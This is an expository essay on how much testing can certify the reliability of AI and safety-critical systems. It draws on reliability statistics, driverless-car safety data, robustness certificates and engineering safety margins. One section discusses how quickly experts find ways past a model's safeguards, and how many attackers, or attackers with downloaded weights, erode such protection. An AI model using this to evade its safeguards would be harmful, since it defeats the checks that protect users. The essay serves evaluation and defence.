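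For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So p is about 3/n.

After n tests with no failures, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, or with 99% confidence that it is below 4.6/n. The 95% means that if the rate were 3/n or higher, at least 95% of such test programmes would have found a failure. It does not mean that the model has a 95% probability of meeting the limit, because that probability also depends on what the evaluators believed about the model beforehand.

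The table applies the rule to a hypothetical service that answers 100 million requests a day.

| Tests, all passed | Failure rate is below | Failures the limit still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every ten days |

A single failure in n tests raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the evaluators need 58% more tests of the unchanged model to support the original claim. If the developer retrains the model to remove the failure, the result is a different model, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a bug fix in safety-critical software can introduce a new fault, and that another long run without failures seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix.

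The rule also assumes that the graders notice every failure. If they catch only a random half, the limit doubles to 6/n. If they always miss one kind of failure, the tests put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one test. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest counting calls to an algorithm instead of hours, and counting miles for driverless cars. The choice matters for AI agents because they may call a model many times in one task. If the failure rate is 3 in a million per call and any failed call spoils the task, a task with 1,000 calls fails about 0.3% of the time.

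### One in a billion

For aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours of testing without failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which fails on average once in 10 billion hours. One failure would take an average of about 1.1 million years to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000.

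The target itself is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so a much looser target would lead to regular disasters. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that such requirements prompted their original paper.

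Finding and fixing bugs does not remove the need for long testing, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

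Their most useful result concerns a program that has run for some time without failing. If the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the failure-free time so far. Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the odds are only even that the program will last another 1,000. To expect even odds of lasting a billion hours, the assessor would have to watch it run for a billion hours first.

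Butler and Finelli found one favourable case, in which a system receives inputs much less often than it can be tested. A flight-control computer may handle ten inputs a second, so testing it takes as long as flying. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They thought this was of little use for real-time systems, but an AI system that reads medical scans or assesses loan applications is much closer to this case. Because copies of an AI system are identical, thousands of computers can also share the testing.

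Running 3 billion tests on such systems may be feasible. It is harder to find 3 billion realistic inputs and decide whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer can take much longer than producing it.

Engineers also certify many critical systems to more modest targets. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The target for its software-based primary protection system was one failure per 1,000 demands, while a separate hardwired system had a target of one per 10,000. By the 99% rule, demonstrating these targets requires about 4,600 and 46,000 failure-free tests, which is practical.

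### The driverless-car record

Driverless cars are the best-known example of these limits, because their developers can compare them with human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock start from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

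Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculate how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. The relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths, so the estimate requires (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common, and a few million miles without one would be enough to compare the fleet with human drivers.

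In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini's defence of this argument. Strigini says the conclusion is right when accident-free driving is the only evidence. He also assumes that neither the system nor its pattern of use changes, but developers often change both.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. But its published comparison does not count deaths separately from serious injuries, so it does not show that those miles were free of fatal crashes. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even one death would raise the 95% upper limit on the fleet's death rate to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the human rate.

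The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares the crashes it must report to US regulators with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same cities. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
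|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row implies about 3 serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. With so few events, chance could easily move the percentage, but the 95% range for the reduction is still roughly 85% to 99% if the benchmark is exact. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports a similar result from an earlier peer-reviewed study, which found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries over 56 million miles.

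One could object that Waymo raises the human figure for minor and moderate injuries to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 75%. The benefit also varies by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear ones fell by only 48%. There were 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, but this difference is too small to be statistically significant.

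The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful human driver. The company also chose the cities and collected much of the data. Still, this seems to be good evidence that the service has reduced injuries where it operates, and it comes almost entirely from counting events, without a theory of how the software drives.

### Gaining confidence on public roads

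Waymo could build its safety record only after its cars were allowed on the road without one. One plan for allowing this is to start with a few cars, wait until they have driven some miles without a serious crash, and then expand. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, argues that this bootstrapping will not work as its supporters hope. He considers it unsafe to run safety tests without a human driver, even if the fleet expands in phases.

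The arithmetic supports him, at least for the early stages. A car ten times as deadly as a human driver would still have a 90% chance of completing its first million miles without a death, and a 34% chance of completing 10 million. With no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula also gives only even odds that a fleet will complete the next stage without a death if each stage doubles the total mileage, and the public bears that risk while the company collects evidence.

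RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) argues that cars may improve faster if companies deploy them before they match the average driver, which could save more lives overall, although a public backlash to the early crashes might halt the industry. This is an argument for accepting a risk, but a short record still doesn't prove that the cars are safe. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping trained operators behind the wheel and working out afterwards what the car would have done without them. The same approach is possible when an AI system drafts decisions for a person to approve, provided the person actually checks them.

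### Can testing alone certify anything?

In *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, Singpurwalla and Lai (2020) ask when a long series of successes can justify certifying a product. They use an especially demanding standard, that every future trial will succeed. They find that the answer depends on the prior, which is the set of probabilities an assessor assigns before seeing any results.

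An assessor might treat every possible number of successes as equally likely. After n passes, the probability that the next m trials will all succeed is then (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After a million passes, the chance that the next billion trials will all succeed is about 0.1%. The probability approaches zero as m grows, however large n is.

Now suppose the assessor starts with a 25% belief that the product is perfect and a 25% belief that it never works, and spreads the remaining 50% evenly across the failure rates in between. After n passes, the probability of perfection is (n + 1) / (n + 3), which is 99.8% after 1,000 tests. The same clean record can therefore give near certainty or no assurance at all, depending on the assessor's initial beliefs.

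Singpurwalla and Lai think the favourable priors are legitimate if they reflect honest opinion, but acknowledge that an opponent could challenge these priors. I expect such a challenge would succeed for a trained model, since few people seriously believe that a large model has no failures.

 A certifier can avoid the question of perfection by asking only whether the failure rate is below a stated limit.

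### Starting from earlier evidence

Even for that easier question, a full prior is hard to justify, because it assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, trace the idea to work by Bishop and colleagues in 2011.

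In one of their examples, the system's failure rate must not exceed one in 10,000 demands. The developers aimed for one in 100,000, and before testing the assessor is 75% confident that they achieved it. Under the most pessimistic prior consistent with this belief, there is a 75% probability that the failure rate is exactly one in 100,000, the worst rate that still meets the developers' goal. There is a 25% probability that it is just over one in 10,000, which makes a system that breaks the limit as hard as possible to detect by testing.

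Imagine 100 systems, 75 of the better type and 25 of the worse. After 20,500 independent tests, about 61 of the better systems and 3 of the worse ones would have a clean record. A system that has passed every test is therefore among the better ones with a probability of 61/64, or about 95%. The general formula is

confidence = θG / (θG + (1 − θ)B)

where θ is the initial confidence, G is the chance that a better system passes every test, and B is the same chance for a worse one.

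| Confidence before testing | Failure-free tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

The rule of 3/n would require 30,000 tests, so an initial confidence of 75% reduces that number by about a third. The danger, shown in the last row, is that an assessor who starts with enough confidence does not need to test at all.

The initial confidence therefore needs evidence. One source is the developer's record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After two successes that chance is 75%, and after eight it is 90%. This works only if the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. For AI models,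 somebody would also have to establish that the earlier models had met the target.

Under this method, a failure during testing greatly increases the amount of testing needed. For driverless cars, Salako and Zhao use a limit of one fatal event per 100 million miles and a goal 100 times stricter. With 75% initial confidence that a car meets the goal, about 186 million miles without a death would give 95% confidence that it meets the limit. After one death, the total rises to about 1.8 billion miles. This is because, under the most pessimistic prior after a death, a car that met the goal would cause at most one death in a million billion miles, so a death strongly suggests that this car doesn't meet it.

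### When tests pass or fail together

All these numbers are valid only if the tests are independent. Suppose evaluators write 100 prompts and have a program reword each one 100 times. If the model always passes or fails all the rewordings of a prompt together, the 10,000 results contain only 100 independent ones. The 95% limit is then 3% instead of 0.03%.

Salako and Zhao's model lets an assessor doubt that test results are independent without having to reject independence. It adds one quantity, the probability that a failure follows another failure. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first, so a system that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 99.99% chance of passing the whole series, however many tests it contains.

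Suppose the assessor in the earlier example, who starts with 75% confidence, also has a 5% suspicion that the tests are linked in this way. After 20,500 clean tests, the assessor's confidence is 89% instead of 95%. It peaks at about 90% after 36,000 clean tests, then falls to 85% after 100,000 and 50% after 270,000.

The reason is that even a good system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail a few times in 270,000, so a record with no failures starts to suggest that something is wrong with the tests. Salako and Zhao mention possible faults such as test cases that are too easy and checkers that miss failures. A few isolated failures can help, because they show that the test results don't all have to come out the same way. Confidence can then rise towards certainty with enough further successes.

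The decline depends on the assessor's belief that the system has some failures. If the assessor were instead 75% confident that the system was perfect, a clean record would never become suspicious, and confidence would level off at about 94%. That assumption may suit a simple reactor protection system, but Salako and Zhao do not think it is realistic for driving software that relies on machine learning. Assessors of such software therefore need separate evidence that the tests are varied and the graders reliable.

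### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Evaluators can run fewer tests if they know where failures are likely. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method for robots and vehicles. Evaluators first fit a statistical model to early test results to estimate where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies. They then use importance sampling, which means testing mostly near that boundary and weighting each result to correct for how often such conditions occur in normal use.

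Suppose a car following another can crash only at certain short distances and high speeds, which make up one in 1,000 ordinary situations. If the car passes 300 tests in those conditions, its crash rate there is below 1%, so its overall rate is below 1 in 100,000. Ordinary random testing would need 300,000 passes to show the same thing.

This approach needs fewer tests because it relies on knowing that crashes cannot happen elsewhere. DNV reserves some tests for ordinary conditions in case the statistical model is wrong, but in this example 300 ordinary tests would rule out only a crash rate above 1%. In two case studies, adaptive cruise control and a small drone, DNV reports tighter limits than random testing gave. Both have measurable conditions, such as speed and height, that can be used to separate where failures could happen from where they could not. It is much harder to do this for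 everything people might ask a chatbot.

Language models give evaluators more information than a pass or a fail. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so evaluators can sometimes calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is, even if it never appears. Suppose the worst of 1,000 prompts has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing that answer, the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in a million chance, and the worst of 100,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. All of these prompts would almost certainly pass an ordinary test. Yet if the pattern continues, the worst of a billion prompts will have a 1 in 10 chance of producing the harmful answer.

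Extending the line like this is reasonable when the rare cases arise in the same way as the milder ones and the evaluators sample both from the same operational profile. Evaluators should also check the forecast by fitting it to a small sample and predicting the result of a larger one before testing the larger one. In this example, a correct prediction from 10,000 prompts to 100,000 would support one tenfold step, but the forecast for a billion prompts needs four more.

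Butler and Finelli explain why the extra steps are risky. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. But if a shared weakness makes them fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence predicts. The researchers could detect this only because the programs failed fairly often.

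A forecast of a language model's failures can be wrong if some of them have a separate cause, just as a sawmill's flawed boards do not lie on the curve for its sound ones. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, the trend among ordinary prompts can't be used to predict it.

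## Can an AI system have a safety margin?

A boiler that has held 1.5 times its working pressure has a safety margin. An inspector can rely on that margin only if the load, here pressure, can be measured, surviving a higher load implies surviving a lower one, and something, such as a relief valve, keeps the load in use below the load in the test.

Evaluators can measure several things that are somewhat like a load on an AI system: how much a disturbance alters the input, how hard a task is, and how long a skilled attacker has to work to make the system fail. The size of a disturbance is the most like pressure, but there is no equivalent of a relief valve to limit it.

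### Noise that hides a small change

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers, one for each colour in each pixel. The size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, a disturbance of size 1 could change one number from fully dark to fully bright, or 1,000 numbers by about 0.03 each.

This load, the size of the disturbance, is easy to measure, but passing an ordinary test at one load does not guarantee passing at a smaller one. A network that labels a picture correctly after a disturbance of size 1 may still get it wrong after one of size 0.5 in a different direction. Randomised smoothing solves this problem. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) built on earlier versions of the method and proved the largest guarantee it can give.

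The method makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to every number in each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network labels all the copies, and the most common label wins. The winner cannot change under any disturbance smaller than the certified radius:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, p_B is the same probability for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5, and p_A and p_B are 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

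The proof works because a small disturbance only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the vote can't change much. In the worst case, a shift of size d reduces the winning share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 could reduce it from 90% to 75%, and a shift of 0.64 could reduce it to a tie. The proof needs no assumptions about the network because it relies only on the distribution of the noise, which the evaluator chose.

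Evaluators have to estimate the vote by sampling, which limits the radius. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, evaluators can be 99.9% confident that that label's true share of the vote is at least 99.93%, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. To double the radius with the same noise, they would need about 90 billion copies. Adding more noise is the practical way to get a larger radius, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise.

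The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that a smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The newer figures come from Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025). *Dual Randomized Smoothing* tested a method by Carlini and colleagues that removes most of the noise from each copy before classifying it. Each figure uses the best noise level for that radius.

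| Certified radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | With noise removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 24% |

At the noise level that certifies 24% of pictures at radius 2, the classifier gets only 56% of undisturbed pictures right, compared with 74% at half that noise. Bensalem and colleagues describe this conflict between robustness and accuracy as a general problem for learned systems. Sun and colleagues reduce it by choosing the noise level separately for each picture. They prove that the guarantee still holds if the chosen level stays the same throughout the certified region.

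Certification is slow. Ordinary smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies took about 14 seconds per small picture on one graphics card. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that calculating the effect of the noise on a simplified local version of the network made certification nearly ten times faster.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling by building a network from steps that never increase the distance between two inputs. If the network's output is 0.5 from the boundary between two labels, no disturbance to the input smaller than 0.5 can change the label. Engineers who test beams rely on small changes having small effects, and this network has that property by design. The largest model has two billion parameters and certifies 22% of ImageNet pictures at radius 1. This is less than half of what smoothing achieves, but the guarantee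 is certain instead of statistical.

Smoothing also requires evaluators to count every noisy copy, including those the system discards as unclear. Suppose it discards nine out of ten copies, and one label gets 90% of the remaining votes. That label's share of all the copies may be only 9%, and the proof applies to this smaller share. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that using the 90% can produce a false certificate. In one of its examples, the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.1. The paper also reports label changes inside the calculated radii for a filter that other researchers had released.

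Even a correct certificate does not bound the load in use. A typical ImageNet picture contains about 150,000 numbers, so a disturbance of size 1 spread evenly over them changes each by less than one of the 255 steps of brightness. Turning the camera slightly can change the picture far more than that, and nothing in the system can prevent it. The certificate protects against nearly invisible alterations, which is useful when an attacker can make only those, but it covers very little of the variation in images from a car's camera.

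### Counting changed words

Language models need a similar guarantee. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to a prompt's formatting made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. Noise from a bell curve can't be added to words, so researchers measure the load as the number of words changed.

One method has the model classify a sentence many times, with different random words hidden each time, and takes the most common label. An attacker's change can't affect a trial in which the changed word is hidden. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each trial shows only four of them. One changed word is visible in 20% of trials, at least one of two in 37%, and at least one of three in 51%. If the original sentence gets the same label in 95% of trials, changing two words can reduce this to 58% at worst, so the label is still the most common.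 Changing three words could reduce it to 44%, and another label could then become the most common.

The drawback is that the model must classify the sentence from a fifth of its words. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by filling the gaps with words of similar meaning. They then group the resulting sentences by meaning and count only the votes from the largest group. Their proof limits how far the unfiltered vote shares can move, but their certificate uses the filtered shares. This appears to be the kind of mistake Khilji and colleagues describe, although their own proofs concern bell-curve noise.

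*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random words and certifies against insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. It deletes a larger share of longer texts, because these usually remain recognisable with more words missing. For the typical text, its certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more altered versions than those of earlier methods. This improvement could amount to only about five more changed words, since a 200-word text with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^33 versions in which exactly five words differ.

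The number of changed words is also a poor measure of severity. Replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" hardly alters an airline review, but adding "not" can reverse its meaning. If the certificate guarantees that the label stays the same after either change, it guarantees a wrong label when the meaning is reversed.

### Reading one in a billion off a curve

Levy and Perl also use random disturbances, but they estimate how often the system fails instead of looking for a radius within which it cannot fail. Their tool, RoMA, randomly alters an input many times within a set limit. For each altered version, it records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be rescaled to follow one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would cross a threshold.

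A safety margin is attractive because a small number of tests can seem to establish a very low failure rate. Suppose the wrong-answer scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a failure requires a score of 0.50. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the chance of crossing it is about one in a billion. A few thousand samples would be enough to fit that curve.

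The calculated failure rate is very sensitive to the assumed distribution, just as a structural design value is when engineers calculate it directly. Suppose one disturbance in 100,000 triggers a separate flaw. Ten thousand samples would miss the flaw 90% of the time. The scores would then still look like a bell curve, and the calculated failure rate would be 10,000 times too low.

Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks differed from the true probabilities by less than 1%, and that RoMA took under 16 minutes where exact counting took hours. For language models given random typing errors, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, but RoMA still estimated robustness at 94.44% in one case where the true figure was 94.61%, and at 93.94% in another where it was 93.84%.

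These comparisons support the method where failures are fairly common. They are weak evidence that it works for rare failures, because an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer holds when the scores don't follow a bell curve. In that case, they suggest narrowing the range of inputs or choosing a related disturbance for which the scores do fit, such as replacing words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors. This makes the calculation valid again, but the certificate would have to exclude typing errors, which few chatbot users could avoid.

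The scheme also doesn't account for attackers. Levy and Perl treat failures as random events, as aviation engineers do with worn parts. An attacker looks for the one disturbance in a billion that causes a failure, so a low average failure rate may offer little protection. A smoothing certificate covers every disturbance within its radius, including any that an attacker chooses.

A companion tool called gRoMA evaluates a whole category, such as pictures of pedestrians, rather than a single input. It averages the results from a random set of pictures that the network already labels correctly. If a braking system misses 5% of pedestrians in undisturbed pictures, the average excludes those failures, and someone has to count them separately.

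Levy and Perl then use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error in that average. They write that a developer can use it to calculate in advance how many samples would certify one failure in a billion with 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. For an allowed error t, the inequality requires

n = ln(100) / (2t²)

If t is one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10^18 tests, which would take about 73,000 years at a million tests per second. The ordinary rule for failure-free tests requires only 4.6 billion tests, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed.

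The difference is so large because Hoeffding's inequality must hold for any scores between 0 and 1, however widely scattered. When nearly every test passes, the results hardly vary, but the inequality does not take that into account. Levy and Perl describe the inequality as notoriously conservative, but at this failure rate it makes their certificate practically impossible to obtain. A regulator could count failures instead.

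The emergency braking example also mixes units. Its target is one failure in a billion hours, but the test measures failures per altered picture. A camera taking ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if any single misread picture could cause a failure, the limit per picture would have to be 36,000 times stricter than the limit per hour. The example is a proof of concept and includes no test results from a real braking system.

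One part of the braking example does address the load in use. Levy and Perl divide the total allowed risk among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, and weight each by how often the car encounters it. For instance, if glare affects one hour in 100 and is allotted half the total risk, the system may fail once in 20 million hours of glare. A developer can check these frequencies against weather and traffic records, which is much easier than showing that glare never exceeds a certain strength.

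### Hard tasks and easy ones

People often assume that someone who can do a hard task can also do easier ones. For example, a teacher will assume that a student who can solve differential equations can add. If this assumption held for AI, evaluators could test a model on very hard tasks and approve it for easier ones, much as engineers test a bridge with heavy trucks and then let cars use it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that this inference fails. It reports tests of 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions, their average was 85.8%.

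Some of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities, since a model that answers 97% of independent questions correctly will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. But models of the same generation can help with research mathematics, so it is surprising that they miscount mugs at all. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text.

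Failures are more common in this exam than in ordinary use, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong in four tries, and they chose questions where a failure would look absurd. The point about order still holds, because if a strong model fails even a few easy questions, then passing the hard ones doesn't guarantee passing the easy ones.

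Perhaps people are the wrong judges of difficulty, and evaluators should rank tasks by how hard they are for the model. *Measured or Real?* (2026) suggests that this is possible but laborious. It covers 2,365 school science questions, each asked in 32 ways that varied the wording, the order of the answers and the number of worked examples. When difficulty for a given model was measured with only one way of asking, its repeatability was at most 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging over all 32 ways raised this to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing.

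Evaluators can measure how difficult a question is for a model only by asking the model many times. By then they know whether it can answer the question, so they don't need a margin to predict the result. An engineer, by contrast, can weigh a truck before it crosses a bridge. Difficulty could serve the same purpose as the truck's weight only if evaluators could tell in advance how hard a new question is for the model. This may be possible within a narrow skill, such as adding numbers of increasing length, but a general-purpose model combines too many skills for a single scale.

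### Minutes of attack

Makers of safes have a margin against deliberate attack. Under UL 687, the American standard for burglary-resistant safes, skilled testers attack a sample with specified tools. The rating gives the number of minutes the safe must resist attack, such as 15, 30 or 60, counting only the time the testers spend working on it.

Attacks on a safe can be ordered by time, because a safe that has resisted a team for 30 minutes has also resisted that team for 15. The owner can also limit the load, which is the length of the attack, by installing an alarm that brings guards within ten minutes. The rating still depends on the testers' skill and tools, and a burglar with a better method may open the safe faster.

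The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, similarly reports how long its experts need to find a way past a model's safeguards. The times have ranged from minutes to hours. They help compare models and track whether safeguards improve, but they are harder to turn into a margin because attackers face no time limit like the guards' arrival.

The problem gets worse with more attackers. Suppose a skilled attacker needs ten hours on average and is equally likely to succeed at any moment. If 100 such attackers work separately, the first will succeed after six minutes on average. A successful attack on a model may also work on every copy, and the attacker can publish it. By contrast, a hundred burglars can't work on the same safe at once, and opening it doesn't open every other safe of that design.

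A company that runs its own model can add something like an alarm by watching for suspicious requests and closing accounts. The relevant load is the number of attempts an attacker can make before the company notices. To claim a margin, the company would have to show that this number is well below what a successful attack needs, and that attackers can't get more attempts by opening more accounts. It can't claim this margin for a model whose weights anyone can download, because attackers can practise in private. Attackers may also change their method in response to the safeguard, which makes a margin harder to show.

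### Factors for what the tests miss

AI developers have begun to use something like partial factors in their safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2024, called for early-warning tests with a safety buffer, so that a model would not reach a dangerous level of ability between rounds of testing.

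Developers also need an allowance for abilities that the tests fail to draw out. Evaluators may write poor prompts, give the model too few tries, or lack a tool that someone later builds. Suppose a developer measures ability by the length of the longest task a model can finish, and considers a model dangerous at 40 hours. If ability might double before the next tests, and better methods might draw out another 50%, the warning level should be 40 / (2 × 1.5), or about 13 hours.

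Whether the allowance should raise or lower the estimate of a model's ability depends on the claim. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, the least consistent model succeeded at least once on almost 99% of the question families but consistently on only 19%. A hospital that wants to rely on this model should use the 19% figure, while an evaluator worried about a dangerous ability should use the 99% figure, since a malicious user can keep trying. Structural engineers make a similar distinction when they assume high values for loads and low values for strengths.

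Evaluators could use old models to calibrate the allowance for undiscovered ability. For each model, they would divide the best result anyone has since obtained from the same weights by the original test result. These ratios would show how much the original evaluators usually missed. That amount is likely to grow as people find better methods, so the developer would also have to state how long the allowance should last, much as timber engineers adjust the result of a short test to account for years of load.

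Suppose a developer wants a safety factor large enough for 95% of future models, and uses the largest ratio seen so far. With 14 past models, the chance that this factor is large enough is about even. Reaching 95% confidence takes 59 models, and they all have to resemble the new one in the relevant ways. A new training method could make the old ratios irrelevant. Developers would also have to publish the cases where their first tests missed a lot, which they may be reluctant to do.

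The allowance for progress between tests is easier to calibrate, because developers can test successive versions of a model during training and record how fast each ability grows. But they could not locate the dangerous level from either set of data. Code committees could set structural safety factors partly by looking at buildings that had stood for decades. The equivalent for dangerous AI abilities would be a long record of models with known abilities and safeguards, including some that had caused serious harm, which is what developers are trying to prevent.

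## What is a certificate worth when use differs from the test?

Annex D of the Eurocode limits a test result to the specifications and loads tested, unless earlier tests or a theory support going further. BSI's 2002 edition also lists influences that tests often miss, such as long duration, larger size and a different environment, and tells engineers to allow for them in the calculation. They can do this even for a timber floor above a swimming pool, because they know roughly how much moisture and time weaken timber.

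AI evaluators have the same problem but much less knowledge to solve it with. They call it distribution shift, a difference between the inputs or conditions in the test and those in use.

### Bridges that outgrew experience

Bridge engineers have sometimes built beyond what they had tested without noticing. In *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977), Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker examined types of bridge that had worked well for years until a new one collapsed. In the forensic engineer Sean Brady's summary of their conclusion, the designers had provided the strength that accepted practice required but had also caused "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour." A factor that hardly mattered in the early bridges became critical as the bridges got bigger.

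The best-known case is the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington state, which collapsed in 1940 in a wind of 42 miles per hour. In the 1850s, John Roebling and other suspension bridge designers knew that wind could destroy a flexible deck, so they added stiffening trusses and extra cables. These additions worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and gradually left them out. The Tacoma Narrows deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, which had opened nine years earlier. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was also more than twice as long relative to its width. Investigators still found that its design followed the accepted practice of the time.

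A record of success can mislead a certifier in the same way. In American Scientist (2004), Henry Petroski describes the iron railway bridge over the River Dee, the longest of its type, which an inspector passed in 1846 and which collapsed the following year. The inspector disliked this form of construction but more or less admitted that he had approved the bridge because so many others seemed to be working.

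Even a test aimed at the right problem can use the wrong load. The Passerelle Solferino is a footbridge in Paris that opened in 1999. Before it opened, 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal whether it would vibrate. It swayed on opening day, and the authorities closed it. The designers had not considered the sideways push of people's steps. When the bridge began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. The load depended partly on how the bridge behaved, much as people's questions to a chatbot depend on its earlier answers.

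### What can shift, and what it costs

The mildest form of distribution shift is a change in the mix of familiar inputs. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of short questions and 2% of long ones. If 90% of the test questions are short, its failure rate on the test is 0.29%. If users ask equal numbers of each, its failure rate in use is 1.05%. Evaluators who recorded the rates for short and long questions separately can calculate the second figure without more tests.

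A system's reliability can also change when some correct answers are more or less common in use than in the test. Suppose a screening program detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. In a clinic where 10% of patients have cancer, two thirds of its warnings are right. In the general population, where perhaps 1% have it, only about 15% are right.

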